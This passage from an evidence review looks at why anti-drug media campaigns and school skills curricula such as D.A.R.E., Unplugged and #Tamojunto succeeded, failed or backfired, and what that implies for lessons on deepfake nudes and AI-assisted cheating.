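| Would definitely not try marijuana | 83.0% | 77.8% | 77.6% | 80.1% |
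| Thought few other kids used it regularly | 62.7% | 53.8% | 52.1% | 53.5% |
| Had started using it | 10.4% | 12.2% | 11.8% | 12.1% |

Young people who recalled more ads later gave answers that were less anti-drug, and the pattern in the second row is too strong to attribute to chance. But nearly all of the difference is between those who recalled hardly any ads and everyone else. If each extra ad did harm, those who recalled 12 or more should have done worse than those who recalled one to three, and they did not. The researchers were uneasy about the group that recalled the fewest ads, because its rate of starting marijuana in the last part of the study was very low and they could not find a reason.

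Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues (2008) published the main results in the journal article *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths*. Most of their analyses showed no effect, but in a few, more exposure at one round was associated with weaker intentions to avoid marijuana, weaker anti-drug norms and more initiation at the next. They measured these associations with gamma, which runs from −1 to 1. For initiation, gamma is based on pairs of teenagers who differ both in exposure and in whether they later started using marijuana. It is the share of pairs in which the more exposed teenager started, minus the share in which the less exposed one did. For exposure in the third round, gamma was 0.11 (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.22), so the more exposed teenager was the one who started in about 55 of every 100 such pairs. This result is barely statistically significant.

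Orwin and colleagues found the same warning sign on a different measure. It appeared among teenagers who recalled specific ads in the first half of 2003 (gamma = 0.19), while general recall showed no reliable association. A result that moves from one measure to another within the same set of interviews deserves less trust than a single significant figure would suggest.

Young people who already used marijuana were no more likely to quit or cut down if they recalled more ads. Parents seemed to respond better. The share who said they had talked with their child about drugs at least twice in six months rose from 79% to 85%. But over the same years, the share of young people who reported such conversations fell from about 54% to 49%, so parents may have been reporting what the ads had taught them they should do.

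### Did the ads cause it?

The campaign ran everywhere at once, so the evaluators had no unexposed comparison group. Instead, they used school grades, family, friends' drug use, taste for risk and other factors to estimate how likely each person was to see many ads, then compared people with similar estimates who recalled seeing different numbers of ads. This method, called propensity scoring, can adjust only for differences the evaluators measured.

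GAO's social scientists judged the evaluation credible and suggested that Congress consider limiting funding until the drug office could show that the campaign worked. The drug office replied that the study was ill suited to measuring impact and that the ads had changed since. GAO accepted that nobody had data on the newer ads, but pointed out that earlier overhauls had not helped.

In the conference presentation *Failure of Intervention or Failure of Evaluation*, Magura (2012) criticized the evaluation's design. One objection is that teenagers who are getting curious about marijuana may notice and remember more ads about it, and may then try it. Asking about the ads first and the drug later doesn't solve this, since the curiosity came before both. The evaluators reduced the problem by studying only people who had not yet used marijuana and by adjusting for their earlier attitudes, but Magura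 objects that they never tested whether those attitudes predicted later recall of the ads.

Magura also found that 25 of the 30 links between exposure in one round and outcomes in the next were not significant, and that the finding on initiation rested on one of six links. With a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 30 tests on average. There were five, but the tests reuse the same teenagers and overlapping questions, so one unrepresentative sample can produce several false positives at once.

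Another objection is that the survey included no drug tests. If the ads made marijuana more shameful, users might have become less willing to admit using it. Such underreporting would make the campaign look more effective than it was, so it can't explain away the unfavorable findings, but it would have undermined a favorable one. Magura would have added drug tests and randomly chosen which media markets received the ads. The drug office had the chance to do this, since the campaign began with a pilot in 12 cities.

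Other analysts have drawn milder conclusions from the same campaign. In *Influence of a Nationwide Social Marketing Campaign on Adolescent Drug Use*, Scheier and Grenard (2010) modeled how each young person's drug use and ad awareness changed with age. Among younger teenagers, both rose together. Among older ones, growing awareness was associated with declines in smoking and binge drinking. The association with marijuana use was similar but could be due to chance. A review, *Health education interventions to reduce cannabis and tobacco smoking-related harms*, includes a study of 2,993 adolescents in which liking the campaign's ads was associated with lower later cannabis use only among those who already used it.

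The case that the campaign failed to help is therefore much stronger than the case that it did harm. After so much exposure, even a modestly effective program should have produced some favorable change in young people's beliefs or drug use. The harm is plausible and small, and this study design could not have settled whether it occurred. Experts surveyed in *Mass media campaigns and the 'file drawer problem'* ranked missing or poor research before launch as the most damaging failure of process, but careful preparation did not protect this campaign. From late 2002 the drug office tested every television ad on an audience before airing it, yet the clearest sign that more young people started using drugs comes from that period. Teenagers in a test audience can say whether they find an ad convincing, but they can't say what it will lead them to believe about their classmates a year later.

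### A different message: "Above the Influence"

In 2005 the drug office relaunched the campaign as "Above the Influence". The new ads presented drugs as a threat to a teenager's independence and goals. One ended with the line "Getting messed up is just another way of leaving yourself behind."

Slater, Kelly and colleagues (*Assessing Media Campaigns Linking Marijuana Non-Use with Autonomy and Aspirations*, 2011) followed students in 20 communities from seventh grade. Ohio State University's *National Anti-Drug Campaign Succeeds In Lowering Marijuana Use, Study Suggests* (2011) reports that by the end of eighth grade, 8% of those who knew of the campaign had taken up marijuana, compared with 12% of those who had not reported seeing it.

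The researchers set out to test their own local program, "Be Under Your Own Influence", by randomly assigning it to communities and schools. Its message was nearly the same as that of the national ads. An earlier study had found that the program roughly halved the number of students who started using marijuana and alcohol. In the new randomized comparison it had no separate effect, which Slater attributed to the national ads overwhelming it. The evidence that the national ads worked comes instead from comparing students who remembered them with students who did not. Teenagers who were already unlikely to use drugs may have liked those ads more and remembered them better. In a passage reproduced by the website Drug Policy Facts, Slater and colleagues answer that the same bias should have made the earlier national campaign look effective too, and it did not. This is a fair reply, although ads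 about ambition may attract ambitious teenagers in a way that ads about brain damage do not.

A second study, *Exposure to the Above the Influence antidrug advertisements and adolescent marijuana use* (2011), did not rely on students remembering the ads. It measured how much of the advertising reached each of 210 media markets and compared this with a national survey of students. Where eighth-grade girls had more exposure, their odds of having used marijuana in the past month were a third lower (odds ratio 0.67, confidence interval 0.52 to 0.87). Boys, and students in tenth and twelfth grade, showed no reliable difference. Christopher Carpenter and colleagues, who ran the study, suggested in HealthDay's *Anti-Drug Message May Reach Young Girls But Not Older Ones* that most older students have already made up their minds. That would not explain why eighth-grade boys didn't respond. An effect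 in one of six groups is weak support for a national campaign, though it is better than anything the campaign's predecessor achieved. Congress gave the campaign no money for fiscal 2012, according to Drug Policy Facts' *ONDCP Continued to Support Media Campaign In Spite of Evidence of Failure*.

Trials of anti-drug media messages elsewhere had similar results. *Perspectives on drugs* (2018), from the European Union's drugs agency, EMCDDA, pooled randomized studies and found no effect on drug use and a weak effect on the intention to use. In some studies, young people said after seeing a campaign that they would like to try drugs. At least two of the four trials that measured drug use tested online programs rather than broadcast ads, so the label "mass media" fits them only loosely. EMCDDA recommends running such campaigns only as part of a rigorous evaluation.

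It also notes that media campaigns have helped to reduce smoking and improve road safety, so mass persuasion can work. However, the evidence on anti-smoking campaigns depends on how the studies were done. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking* followed American twelfth-graders into adulthood and found that those with more exposure to anti-tobacco ads were no less likely to start smoking, whereas most studies that surveyed people only once had found a benefit.

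### How a warning can backfire

A warning implies that enough people are doing the thing to make a warning necessary. Orwin and colleagues call this a "meta-message", and their data fit it fairly well. Young people who recalled more anti-drug ads were more likely to think that their peers used marijuana regularly. Of those who thought at least some of their peers did, 21% had started using it a year later, compared with 9% of those who thought few or none did. Some of that gap must come from teenagers who were right about their friends. In *Peer substance use overestimation among French university students* (2010), Riou Franca, Dautzenberg and colleagues found that students who had seen cannabis prevention campaigns were more likely to overestimate how many of their peers used it, but a single survey can't show whether the campaigns or the overestimates came first.

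The best evidence comes from an experiment on theft. The psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues left marked pieces of petrified wood along paths in an Arizona national park where visitors often took the wood. Where a sign lamented that many past visitors had taken wood, people took about 8% of the marked pieces. Where a sign asked visitors not to take any, they took under 2%.

Deepfake warnings can easily make the same mistake, because many people can know of one maker. Suppose that 1 student in 200 has made a deepfake nude, and that each student would hear of any case among 100 peers. The chance that none of the 100 has made one is 0.995^100, or about 61%, so about 39% of students know of a case. In a school of 1,000, that means five students have made an image and about 390 know of one. A speaker who tells an assembly that "4 in 10 of you know of a case" would be correct, but many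 in the audience will take it to mean that the practice is common.

Actual figures for how many students know of a case are lower. Laird and colleagues, for example, found 15%, which is what one would expect at a rate of 1 in 200 if each student heard about some 32 peers. The calculation also treats cases as independent, but a single image can go around a whole grade, so the students who know of a case can be concentrated in certain schools.

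Warnings can also backfire by provoking defiance, which psychologists call reactance. People who feel that someone is taking away a freedom may try to regain it by doing what they were told not to do. In 1976 James Pennebaker and Deborah Sanders put signs in university washrooms and found more graffiti where a sign sternly forbade it than where a sign asked politely. The study measured actual behavior, though a trivial kind. Reactance is a poor explanation for the anti-drug campaign's results, however. On average, young people disagreed that the ads exaggerated the problem, and exposure did not reliably change their attitudes to marijuana itself. It did change their impression of other people, as the meta-message account predicts.

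The third way is to tell people that a tool exists. The nearest good evidence comes from suicide prevention. In 2017 John Ayers and colleagues reported that American internet searches about suicide were 19% higher than expected in the 19 days after Netflix released a drama about a girl's suicide. Searches for both suicide methods and helplines rose, so publicity can lead people to look for dangerous information as well as help.

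The evidence on nudify apps is indirect, but the apps' own advertising probably matters more than any lesson. The research firm Graphika reported in 2023 that links promoting such services on Reddit and X had increased more than twentyfold that year, and most people in Thorn's 2024 survey who had made such images had found their tool through social media. The surge of images from Grok doesn't help to separate the effect of publicity from that of easier access, because users heard about the feature and gained one-click access to it at the same time.

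Warning students about nudify apps may lead some who had never heard of them to try one. If 300 students in a school of 1,000 have never heard of the apps, and 1 in 200 of them would try one after learning of it, an assembly would create one or two new users. If the school already has 20 users, the assembly would have to stop about 8% of them to offset the new ones. A speaker can reduce this risk by describing the act and the harm to the victim without naming or demonstrating an app. The risk is greater in younger classes, where more students have never heard of the apps.

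### Fear and the threat of punishment

Many warnings also try to frighten. Kim Witte's 1992 model of fear appeals holds that people weigh how serious and likely the threat is and whether they can do anything about it. If the threat looks real and the remedy manageable, they act on the danger. If they see no remedy, they deal with the fear instead, for example by deciding that the message is nonsense. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled over 200 samples in 2015 and found that fear appeals had a modest average effect (about 0.29 standard deviations) on attitudes, intentions and behavior together, and a larger one when the message also told people what they could do. A stricter 2013 analysis by Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues used only experiments that measured behavior and varied both the threat and people's sense that they could act, and it found that the threat made a difference only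 when people felt able to act.

Most of that research concerns danger to oneself, such as cancer. Its results may not carry over to warnings about deepfakes, which depend on a teenager caring about harm to somebody else or fearing being caught. Witte's second condition still suggests a gap in current lessons, which tend to cover the penalty but not what a student can do when a friend asks for a photo, or when he has already made an image and regrets it.

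Deterrence theory, which goes back to the eighteenth-century jurist Cesare Beccaria, holds that punishment deters according to how certain, quick and severe people expect it to be. In a 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more consistently than the severity of the sentence. Evidence on the speed of punishment is more limited.

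Catching more makers is likely to deter students better than suspending them for longer, even when both raise the average penalty by the same amount. If a school catches 1 maker in 50 and suspends those it catches for 10 days, the average penalty per maker is a fifth of a day. Catching twice as many or doubling the suspension would double that average. But a student who expects never to be caught has little reason to care how long the suspension is, and teenagers tend to give little weight to distant consequences.

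Scared Straight programs are an extreme example of trying to deter people through fear. They took young offenders, or children thought likely to offend, into prisons where inmates described life inside, often by shouting at them. Anthony Petrosino and colleagues reviewed nine randomized trials in 2002 and updated the review in 2013. In the seven that reported reoffending, the odds that a young person would offend again were about 1.7 times as high in the program group as in the control group. James Finckenauer's trial of the best-known program, at Rahway prison in New Jersey, found that 41% of participants committed a new offense within six months, against 11% of controls. That trial was small and its random assignment partly broke down, but the pooled result also showed more reoffending among participants. The trials do not show why, but participants may have admired the inmates, resented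 the shouting or learned from each other.

Schools also rely on severe punishment in responding to deepfakes. Laird and colleagues found that most teachers who knew of a student caught sharing one said the school had imposed a long suspension, expelled the student or referred the case to the police. In 2024 a California district expelled five eighth-graders over fake nudes of classmates. Scared Straight is an imperfect comparison because it staged a fright, often for children who had not been convicted of anything, while these schools punished students for something they had done. A 2010 review, also by Petrosino and colleagues, is a closer comparison for police referral. It pooled 29 randomized trials in which young offenders either went through the juvenile justice system or were diverted from it. Going through the system did not reduce later offending, and on most measures it slightly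 increased it.

A school can still have good reason to punish students who make deepfakes. Removing a student may protect the victim, who might otherwise sit beside him every day, and this can justify removal whether or not it deters anyone. But severe penalties may make offenders less likely to be caught. Schools learn of most cases from student reports, and few teenagers feel comfortable reporting to school staff even now. A girl who knows that her report could put a classmate before a court may decide to say nothing, and so may friends who saw the image. Whether this happens with deepfakes is unknown, but a school could find out by asking students whether the likely penalty would put them off reporting.

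### Correcting what students believe about each other

If an exaggerated idea of what others do encourages misuse, the remedy is to tell people what others actually do. Social norms theory, which Wesley Perkins and Alan Berkowitz put forward in 1986 after studying student drinking, starts from the finding that most people overestimate how much their peers drink. In the French survey, 84% of students overestimated smoking among their peers and 55% overestimated cannabis use. Norm correction can use posters that give the true figure for a school, or personal feedback that compares someone's own behavior with what they thought others did and what others actually do.

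The feedback has modest effects. *The efficacy of Personalized Normative Feedback interventions across addictions* (Saxton, Rodda and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 34 randomized trials, 28 of them on alcohol. In the short term, feedback slightly reduced how often people drank and how severe their drinking problems were. It had no effect on illicit drug use, though only three trials covered it, all on cannabis. In 2015, David Foxcroft and colleagues reviewed 70 trials with about 45,000 students for the Cochrane network and concluded that the effects of norm correction on student drinking were too small to be of practical use. The reviews agree more on the size of the effect than on whether it is worthwhile. Feedback by computer costs almost nothing per student, so even a small gain may justify the expense.

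Bullying is the closest comparison for AI misuse that hurts classmates. Perkins and colleagues put up posters in five New Jersey middle schools with true figures from each school's survey, showing for instance that most students did not bully. Reported bullying fell by 17% to 35%, and it fell most where the most students remembered the posters. There were no comparison schools, so the fall could have had other causes.

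Telling people the average may lead those who are already doing better to do worse. In a 2007 study, Wesley Schultz and colleagues left notes at nearly 300 homes in a California town comparing each household's electricity use with that of its neighbors. Households above the average cut their use by 1.2 kilowatt-hours a day, but those below it increased theirs by 0.9. When the researchers added a smiling face for low users and a frowning one for high users, the low users stayed low. The smiling face added an injunctive norm, a signal that others approved of their restraint. Saxton and colleagues can't show whether learning the average also leads light drinkers to drink more, because they included only trials of people who already drank, gambled or used drugs at a risky level. A message to a whole school also reaches students below that level.

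For deepfake nudes, the risk that publicizing the true average will pull up those below it looks small, because almost every student has made none and the average is close to zero. Students may also overestimate how common it is, since the share of minors who suspect friends or classmates of making such images is higher than the roughly 2% of teens who admit to it. A school could truthfully say that about 98 in 100 teenagers say they have never done this, and that most think it does real harm. The point about harm matters because, from the figure alone, teenagers who have done it would learn only that they are unusual, and some boys may like that.

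Norm correction is harder to use for schoolwork. In the spring 2024 survey that Kapoor described, roughly 6% of all undergraduates admitted to cheating with AI, so a campus could have put up posters saying that most students don't. AI use has spread since then, and if a new survey found that half the class now breaks the rules, the honest half would learn from the published figure that they are losing out. Norm correction only helps when fewer students cheat than people believe, so a school has to survey its own students before deciding whether to print the posters.

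## Practising refusal and decision skills in class

A student can learn from accurate figures on a poster that few classmates make deepfakes and still not know what to say when a friend sends him one. Skills curricula have students practice responding to such situations in class. Drug educators adopted these curricula after facts-only lessons increased knowledge but changed behavior little, so nearly all the evidence on them concerns drugs.

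### What students do in the lessons

These curricula rest on the theory that teenagers start using drugs because social influences give them mistaken ideas of how common and acceptable drug use is (Sanchez, Valente and colleagues, 2017, *The #Tamojunto Drug Prevention Program in Brazilian Schools*). The curricula therefore try to correct those ideas and teach students how to resist the influences.

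In Unplugged, a European drug prevention program for students aged about 12 to 14, ordinary teachers with two days of training deliver 12 weekly lessons of about 50 minutes, each with three to five activities. *Effectiveness evaluation of the school-based drug prevention program #Tamojunto2.0* (Sanchez, Valente and colleagues, 2019) lists the lessons of a Brazilian edition. Students start by agreeing on class rules and acting out situations about belonging to a group. They discuss what makes people more or less likely to drink, then compare their impressions with actual data, which is the norm correction. After a quiz on smoking, they practice expressing emotions, standing up for themselves and getting to know new people, mostly through games and role play. A later lesson returns to the effects of drugs, and the last three cover coping with negative feelings, solving problems and setting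 goals.

Refusal practice is more explicit in keepin' it REAL, an American program whose last word stands for four responses to an offer: refuse, explain, avoid and leave. *Integrated Education Models for Addressing Substance Use Among Schoolchildren* (Tewari, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes the program's ten interactive lessons and five videos that students wrote, acted in and filmed. In a typical rehearsal, a student tries a response to an invented offer, hears from the teacher or classmates how it came across, and tries again. Without the feedback, he may repeat a response that would fail with a real friend. Later lessons can make the situation harder, and the weeks between lessons give him time to try the skill outside class.

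Rehearsal can teach students the specific behavior they practice. Tewari and colleagues describe an experiment in which third-graders who rehearsed an eight-step response did better on the practiced behavior than those who only received information. But the experiment had only 34 children in three groups, and the groups did not differ in general assertiveness or decision-making.

### Features of the more effective programs

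*A Systematic Review of Effective Youth Prevention Education* (Jones, Mitchell and Walsh, 2014), the broadest guide to designing such lessons, was written to improve online-safety teaching. It covers 31 meta-analyses (studies that each combine the results of many others) of programs on drugs, violence, risky sex, depression and other problems. For each program feature, the reviewers counted how many meta-analyses found that programs with it did significantly better, significantly worse or about the same.

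| Feature | Meta-analyses | Better | No difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active practice, compared with lectures or information only | 13 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| A single session, compared with several | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Up to about 12 sessions, compared with more | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Homework | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Booster sessions, usually a year or more later | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Students as leaders or co-leaders | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
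| Teachers or other school staff as leaders | 15 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Outside specialists as leaders | 14 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Police officers as leaders | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| High-risk groups, compared with everyone | 13 | 8 | 4 | 1 |

Two further meta-analyses found better results for programs that taught skills in steps, had students practice them, gave them enough time and set specific goals. The results on length suggest that a program needs several sessions but gains little from continuing for months. A single assembly, or a 17-minute online course like the one Elliston Berry helped launch, falls into the weakest category if it is all the school does.

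The counts don't show how large any advantage was, and some of the same trials probably appear in several meta-analyses. Features also tend to occur together. For instance, specialists were more likely than other leaders to deliver a program as designed, which may explain their better results. The only finding on homework comes from depression programs, and the only one on boosters comes from smoking programs. Active practice has the strongest support, but the programs that used it usually differed from lectures in content too, a problem that also affects Tobler's comparison of interactive and lecture-style drug education.

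### D.A.R.E. and keepin' it REAL

Drug Abuse Resistance Education (D.A.R.E.) was designed with many of these features. The Los Angeles police and a local school district started it in 1983. A uniformed officer came to class once a week for 17 weeks and taught children about drugs, self-esteem, making decisions and resisting peer pressure, with some role play and homework. By 2007, more than three-quarters of American school districts had a D.A.R.E. program, according to Pan and Bai (2009), in *A Multivariate Approach to a Meta-Analytic Review of the Effectiveness*.

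Pan and Bai combined 20 studies that compared D.A.R.E. students with others. The average effect on drug use was 0.05 standard deviations, which would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 52nd percentile. The effect on attitudes, self-esteem and social skills was 0.10. The most favorable result on drug use, 0.36, came from a study with only 28 students in its control group and no follow-up after the program ended. Four of the studies that measured drug use had multilevel models, which account for similarities between students at the same school. Their effects were 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 and −0.05, which average zero. Parents and teachers still liked the program, which helps explain why schools kept it.

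In 2009 D.A.R.E. began to replace its old lessons with keepin' it REAL, which had shown some good results. But Sanchez, Valente and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a school-based substance use prevention program taught by police officers*, point out that those results came from versions other than the one D.A.R.E. adopted. Most were from seventh-grade classes with ordinary teachers, and the best were among Latino students. When researchers tested a fifth-grade version, substance use rose more over three years among students who took it than among controls. The only published study of D.A.R.E.'s own version measured skills and confidence, such as how sure students were that they could explain refusing a cigarette, but not drug use.

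Brazil's military police teach a translation of that version under the name PROERD. Sanchez and colleagues tested it in 30 São Paulo schools with 1,727 fifth-graders and 2,303 seventh-graders. They randomly assigned schools to receive either ten lessons from trained officers or no prevention program. Nine months after the first survey, the program had made no detectable difference to the use of any drug. For example, the odds ratio for a first drink among seventh-graders was 1.05 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.28).

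One result suggested harm. Among seventh-graders who had already been binge drinking, 24 of 40 in the program group were still binge drinking at follow-up, compared with 12 of 35 controls (odds ratio 3.38, interval 1.27 to 9.05). But this was one of nine such comparisons, and nine independent tests of a program with no effect would produce at least one false positive more than a third of the time. The result is a reason to do more research on students who already drink, though it is only weak evidence that the lessons made their drinking worse.

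The researchers suspect that the translation didn't suit its audience. In the lessons, American teenagers planned to bring wine to a game, whereas young Brazilians more often drink vodka or rum, and the scenes set in school did not look Brazilian. That might explain why the program failed, but the trial can't separate the effect of the foreign examples from that of the police teachers or the curriculum itself.

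### Unplugged in Europe and Brazil

Unplugged started with better evidence. *Prevention of Alcohol, Tobacco, and Illicit Drug Use Among Youth*, a review of European programs, describes a trial of 7,079 students in seven countries, 81% of whom remained after 18 months. Fabrizio Faggiano and colleagues reported in 2010 that, by then, students in the program had about 20% lower odds of having been drunk in the past month, and fewer used cannabis frequently. An early reduction in daily smoking had disappeared. According to Tewari and colleagues, the program did not reduce how often students drank overall. A Czech trial with 1,874 students found less cannabis use among those in the program. *What's New in Addiction Prevention in Young People* reports that students at highest risk had a 26% probability of using cannabis with the program and 33% without it.

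Brazil's health ministry adopted the program in 2013, and a team led by Zila Sanchez at the Federal University of São Paulo evaluated three successive versions.

The 2013 version of Unplugged was nearly a direct translation, except that information on crack and cocaine replaced the material on heroin. *Efficacy evaluation of the school program Unplugged for drug use prevention* (Sanchez, Sanudo and colleagues, 2016) compared 2,185 students in 16 schools. Marijuana use and binge drinking rose among the controls but not among students in the program. The researchers did not randomly assign the schools, so the two groups may have changed differently even without the program.

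For 2014, the ministry rewrote parts of the program and renamed it #Tamojunto. Brazilian policy at the time favored harm reduction, which tries to make drug use less dangerous without requiring abstinence, and the ministry removed language that sounded like a "War on Drugs." It cut sentences such as "Do not drink alcohol because it is not healthy" from the alcohol lesson. It added discussion questions, including "Why do some people drink alcohol but not get drunk?" and one about how to avoid becoming dependent.

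Sanchez and colleagues then randomly assigned 72 schools to #Tamojunto or to no program. Among students who had never drunk alcohol, those in the program were 30% more likely to have their first drink within nine months (risk ratio 1.30, interval 1.13 to 1.49). Program students were 22% less likely to start using inhalants (risk ratio 0.78, interval 0.63 to 0.96). After 21 months, they were still 13% more likely to have started drinking (interval 1.01 to 1.27). The nine-month analysis covers only 63% of the students who answered the first survey, because the rest were absent later or the researchers could not match their anonymous codes.

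In 2018 the ministry restored the European alcohol lesson, removed the harm-reduction material and called the result #Tamojunto2.0. *A cluster randomized controlled trial evaluating the effectiveness of the school-based drug* (2021) reports a trial of this version with 5,208 eighth-graders in 73 schools.

| Version | Alcohol lesson | Test | Result for alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, 2013 | European | 16 schools, not randomized | Binge drinking rose among controls only |
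| #Tamojunto, 2014 | Rewritten for harm reduction | 72 schools, randomized | More first drinks: risk ratio 1.30 (1.13 to 1.49) |
| #Tamojunto2.0, 2019 | European again | 73 schools, randomized | Fewer first drinks: odds ratio 0.78 (0.64 to 0.96). Binge drinking: 0.93 (0.76 to 1.15) |

The researchers had chosen binge drinking in the past month as the main outcome in 2019, and the program did not reliably change it. The interval for the change in odds runs from a reduction of about a quarter to an increase of 15%. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was 0.01, so the results were about 100 times more probable if the program made no difference than if it had the effect the researchers specified. The reduction in first drinks is still worthwhile, but it may be only a delay. A later survey could have shown whether it lasted, but it was canceled because of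 the pandemic.

### Did the alcohol lesson cause the harm?

The rewritten lesson is the most likely cause of the harm, which appeared in the one version that included the lesson but not in the versions before and after. The harm concerned alcohol, the lesson's subject, while inhalant use fell. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce two randomized results as far apart as those of 2014 and 2019. The effect is also plausible, because students who discuss why some people drink without getting drunk may conclude that drinking is normal and can be safe. Sanchez and colleagues thought the lesson might have made students curious.

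But schools were not randomly assigned to one alcohol lesson or the other. The 2014 trial took place in six cities and included some seventh-graders, while the 2019 trial covered eighth-graders in three cities. The ministry had also shortened activities throughout #Tamojunto, and local authorities had cut the teachers' training by 30%. Any of these differences could account for part of the reversal.

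Harm reduction does not always backfire. Tewari and colleagues describe an Australian program, the School Health and Alcohol Harm Reduction Project, that taught students to recognize and manage risky drinking situations. Risky drinking and alcohol-related harm fell in a non-randomized study of 2,300 students. Such lessons may help teenagers who already drink but unsettle 12-year-olds who don't. Testing this would require a trial that gives half of its schools the European alcohol lesson and half the rewritten one, and keeps the other 11 lessons the same.

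Weak delivery does not explain the harm well. Results were better in 2019, when only 67% of classes completed all 12 lessons, than in 2014, when 89% did. Delivering the lessons as planned helps only if the content is sound, because otherwise it spreads the harm more efficiently.

### Whether the practice is what works

*Effects on secondary outcomes of the Brazilian version of the European unplugged* (2022) reports that students in the 2019 trial made small gains on a knowledge test and had a small increase in negative beliefs about alcohol, but it found no evidence of better refusal or decision-making skills. If rehearsal were what made successful programs work, their students should be better at refusing. However, the researchers measured these skills by questionnaire, so they may have missed an improvement that would show in a real conversation.

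Older American research shows the same pattern. *Skill vs. Disposition* (Hansen and McNeal, 2025) reviews trials that measured which short-term effects, such as better skills or changed beliefs, accounted for changes in drug use. In the Adolescent Alcohol Prevention Trial, some students practiced resisting pressure, and others learned how few of their peers used drugs or approved of them. The practice improved resistance skills but did not reduce drug use, while the lessons about peers did reduce it. Life Skills Training reduced smoking by changing beliefs about how common and acceptable smoking was. Its gains in decision-making and social skills did not explain the reduction. The European program Unplugged was an exception, since better refusal skills accounted for part of its effect.

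Hansen and McNeal also calculated how strongly each outcome was related to drug use in data from 25 projects. The correlation was 0.51 for intending not to use drugs and 0.28 for beliefs about peers, but only 0.18 for refusal skill. They conclude that programs should concentrate on intentions, norms and students' sense that drugs would get in the way of the life they want. The correlations overstate the case for this, because a student who already smokes will naturally report little intention to avoid smoking, which alone produces a high correlation. They tested the idea on 630 students whose classes were not randomly assigned, using All Stars, a curriculum that Hansen developed.

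Norms can be just as hard to change. Sanchez, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *The role of normative beliefs in the mediation of a school-based drug*, found no evidence that #Tamojunto changed the beliefs it targeted. Their scale asked whether students agreed with statements such as "Using drugs is fun," so it measured students' own attitudes, not what they thought their classmates did or approved of.

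Role play may still be useful even if it doesn't make students better at refusing. When a whole class acts out turning down an offer, each student sees that the others find refusing normal, which is a form of norm correction. This would explain why active programs do better than lectures even though refusal skill rarely accounts for the benefit. No trial here tested that explanation directly.

### Other programs that did nothing or did harm

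Skills programs do somewhat better on average than these cases suggest. A 2014 Cochrane review by Faggiano and colleagues covered 51 studies and found that programs combining general life skills with resistance to social influence had small protective effects on drug use. But results vary widely, and harmful outcomes are not rare. Sanchez and colleagues cite a 2002 review that counted 43 of them in 17 studies of prevention programs.

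The largest harmful result among the 43 studies Tewari and colleagues reviewed came from a trial of Take Charge of Your Life, a program taught by D.A.R.E. officers. It had ten lessons in seventh grade and seven more in ninth, on norms, consequences, decisions and resistance, so it met most of the criteria for a good curriculum. The trial covered 83 groups of schools and began with 17,320 students. By eleventh grade, students in the program group were more likely than controls to have drunk alcohol or smoked in the past month. The increase was concentrated among those who had not used any substances at the start. Students who were already using marijuana at the start used less of it than similar students in the control group.

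Two other programs have been reported to cause harm, but the evidence is too weak to prove it. Project ALERT, a two-year middle-school curriculum, reduced smoking and marijuana initiation in one trial of 4,276 students. Another trial had mixed results that depended on whether schools had met federal targets for test scores. Tewari and colleagues say in their text that substance use increased in schools that missed the targets, but their summary table reports a "negative effect" on marijuana use in schools that met them, which could even mean that use fell. Their account of REAL Groups, which added small-group sessions to keepin' it REAL for fifth-graders, is also inconsistent. The text reports a larger increase in marijuana use among participants, while the table reports no significant change in behavior. Only 115 children were in the groups, and marijuana use is rare at age 10 or 11, so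 a handful of children could produce such a difference.

Project Northland Chicago is a clearer failure. It combined student-led lessons, parent activities and community organizing over three years, and staff delivered it faithfully. Among 4,259 students, it made no significant difference to alcohol, tobacco or marijuana use.

### What an AI lesson would rehearse

An equivalent lesson on AI misuse would have students rehearse specific situations they are likely to face. This design is untested, and the drug trials give reason to expect modest results.

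Students could, for example, practise responding to a fake nude of a classmate that arrives in a group chat. They could work in threes, with a blank card standing in for the image. One plays the sender, one the receiver and one an observer with a short checklist. The receiver has to avoid forwarding the image, say something brief to the sender and decide which adult to tell. After the observer reports what happened, they swap roles and try a harder case, such as a close friend asking for a photo of a girl to put through an app. The four responses from keepin' it REAL fit reasonably well: refuse to pass it on, explain why, avoid chats where this happens, or leave. Teachers would need to let students opt out quietly, since someone in the room may have been a target.

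Students could also practise deciding what to disclose just before they hand in an essay. Using their own teacher's rule, they could sort cases such as a grammar tool that fixed commas, a chatbot that suggested an outline and a chatbot that wrote a paragraph. For each case they would find the rule, decide whether it covers what the tool did, and write one sentence naming the tool and what it did. If the rule is unclear, they would practise asking the teacher before the deadline. The teacher could then check their answers, and for homework students would attach a real disclosure to their next assignment.

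Rehearsal suits both tasks because students may want to do the right thing but not know how. It helps much less with a boy who makes a fake image alone, or a student who knows the disclosure rule and plans to hide the AI's work. Hansen and McNeal's review suggests adding activities that address norms and intentions, such as a class discussion of what students actually think of people who share fakes.

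Several lessons and a short repeat the next year would match what Jones and colleagues found, though the right number of lessons is a guess. They suggest building online topics into existing programs on bullying or sex education, because schools have little time for a separate course. Older students could help lead the lessons.

The alcohol lesson in Brazil also suggests that teachers should word their questions carefully. Asking a class how someone could use a nudify app without hurting anyone invites students to infer that some use is acceptable, as does asking how to drink without getting drunk. An AI lesson can let students discuss what to say and whom to tell, but it should state plainly that they must not make or share nudified images.

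## Changing how the peer group and the school respond

Refusal lessons prepare individual students to resist pressure, while whole-school anti-bullying programs try to change how everyone else responds, including the classmates who watch and the adults who hear about it later. In many trials these programs have modestly reduced bullying, but mostly among children younger than the teenagers who make deepfakes.

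### How classmates reward a bully

Researchers usually define bullying as deliberate, repeated harm by someone with more power than the victim. The definition comes from Dan Olweus, a psychologist who worked in Norway, where the suicides of several boys in the 1980s turned bullying into a field of research.

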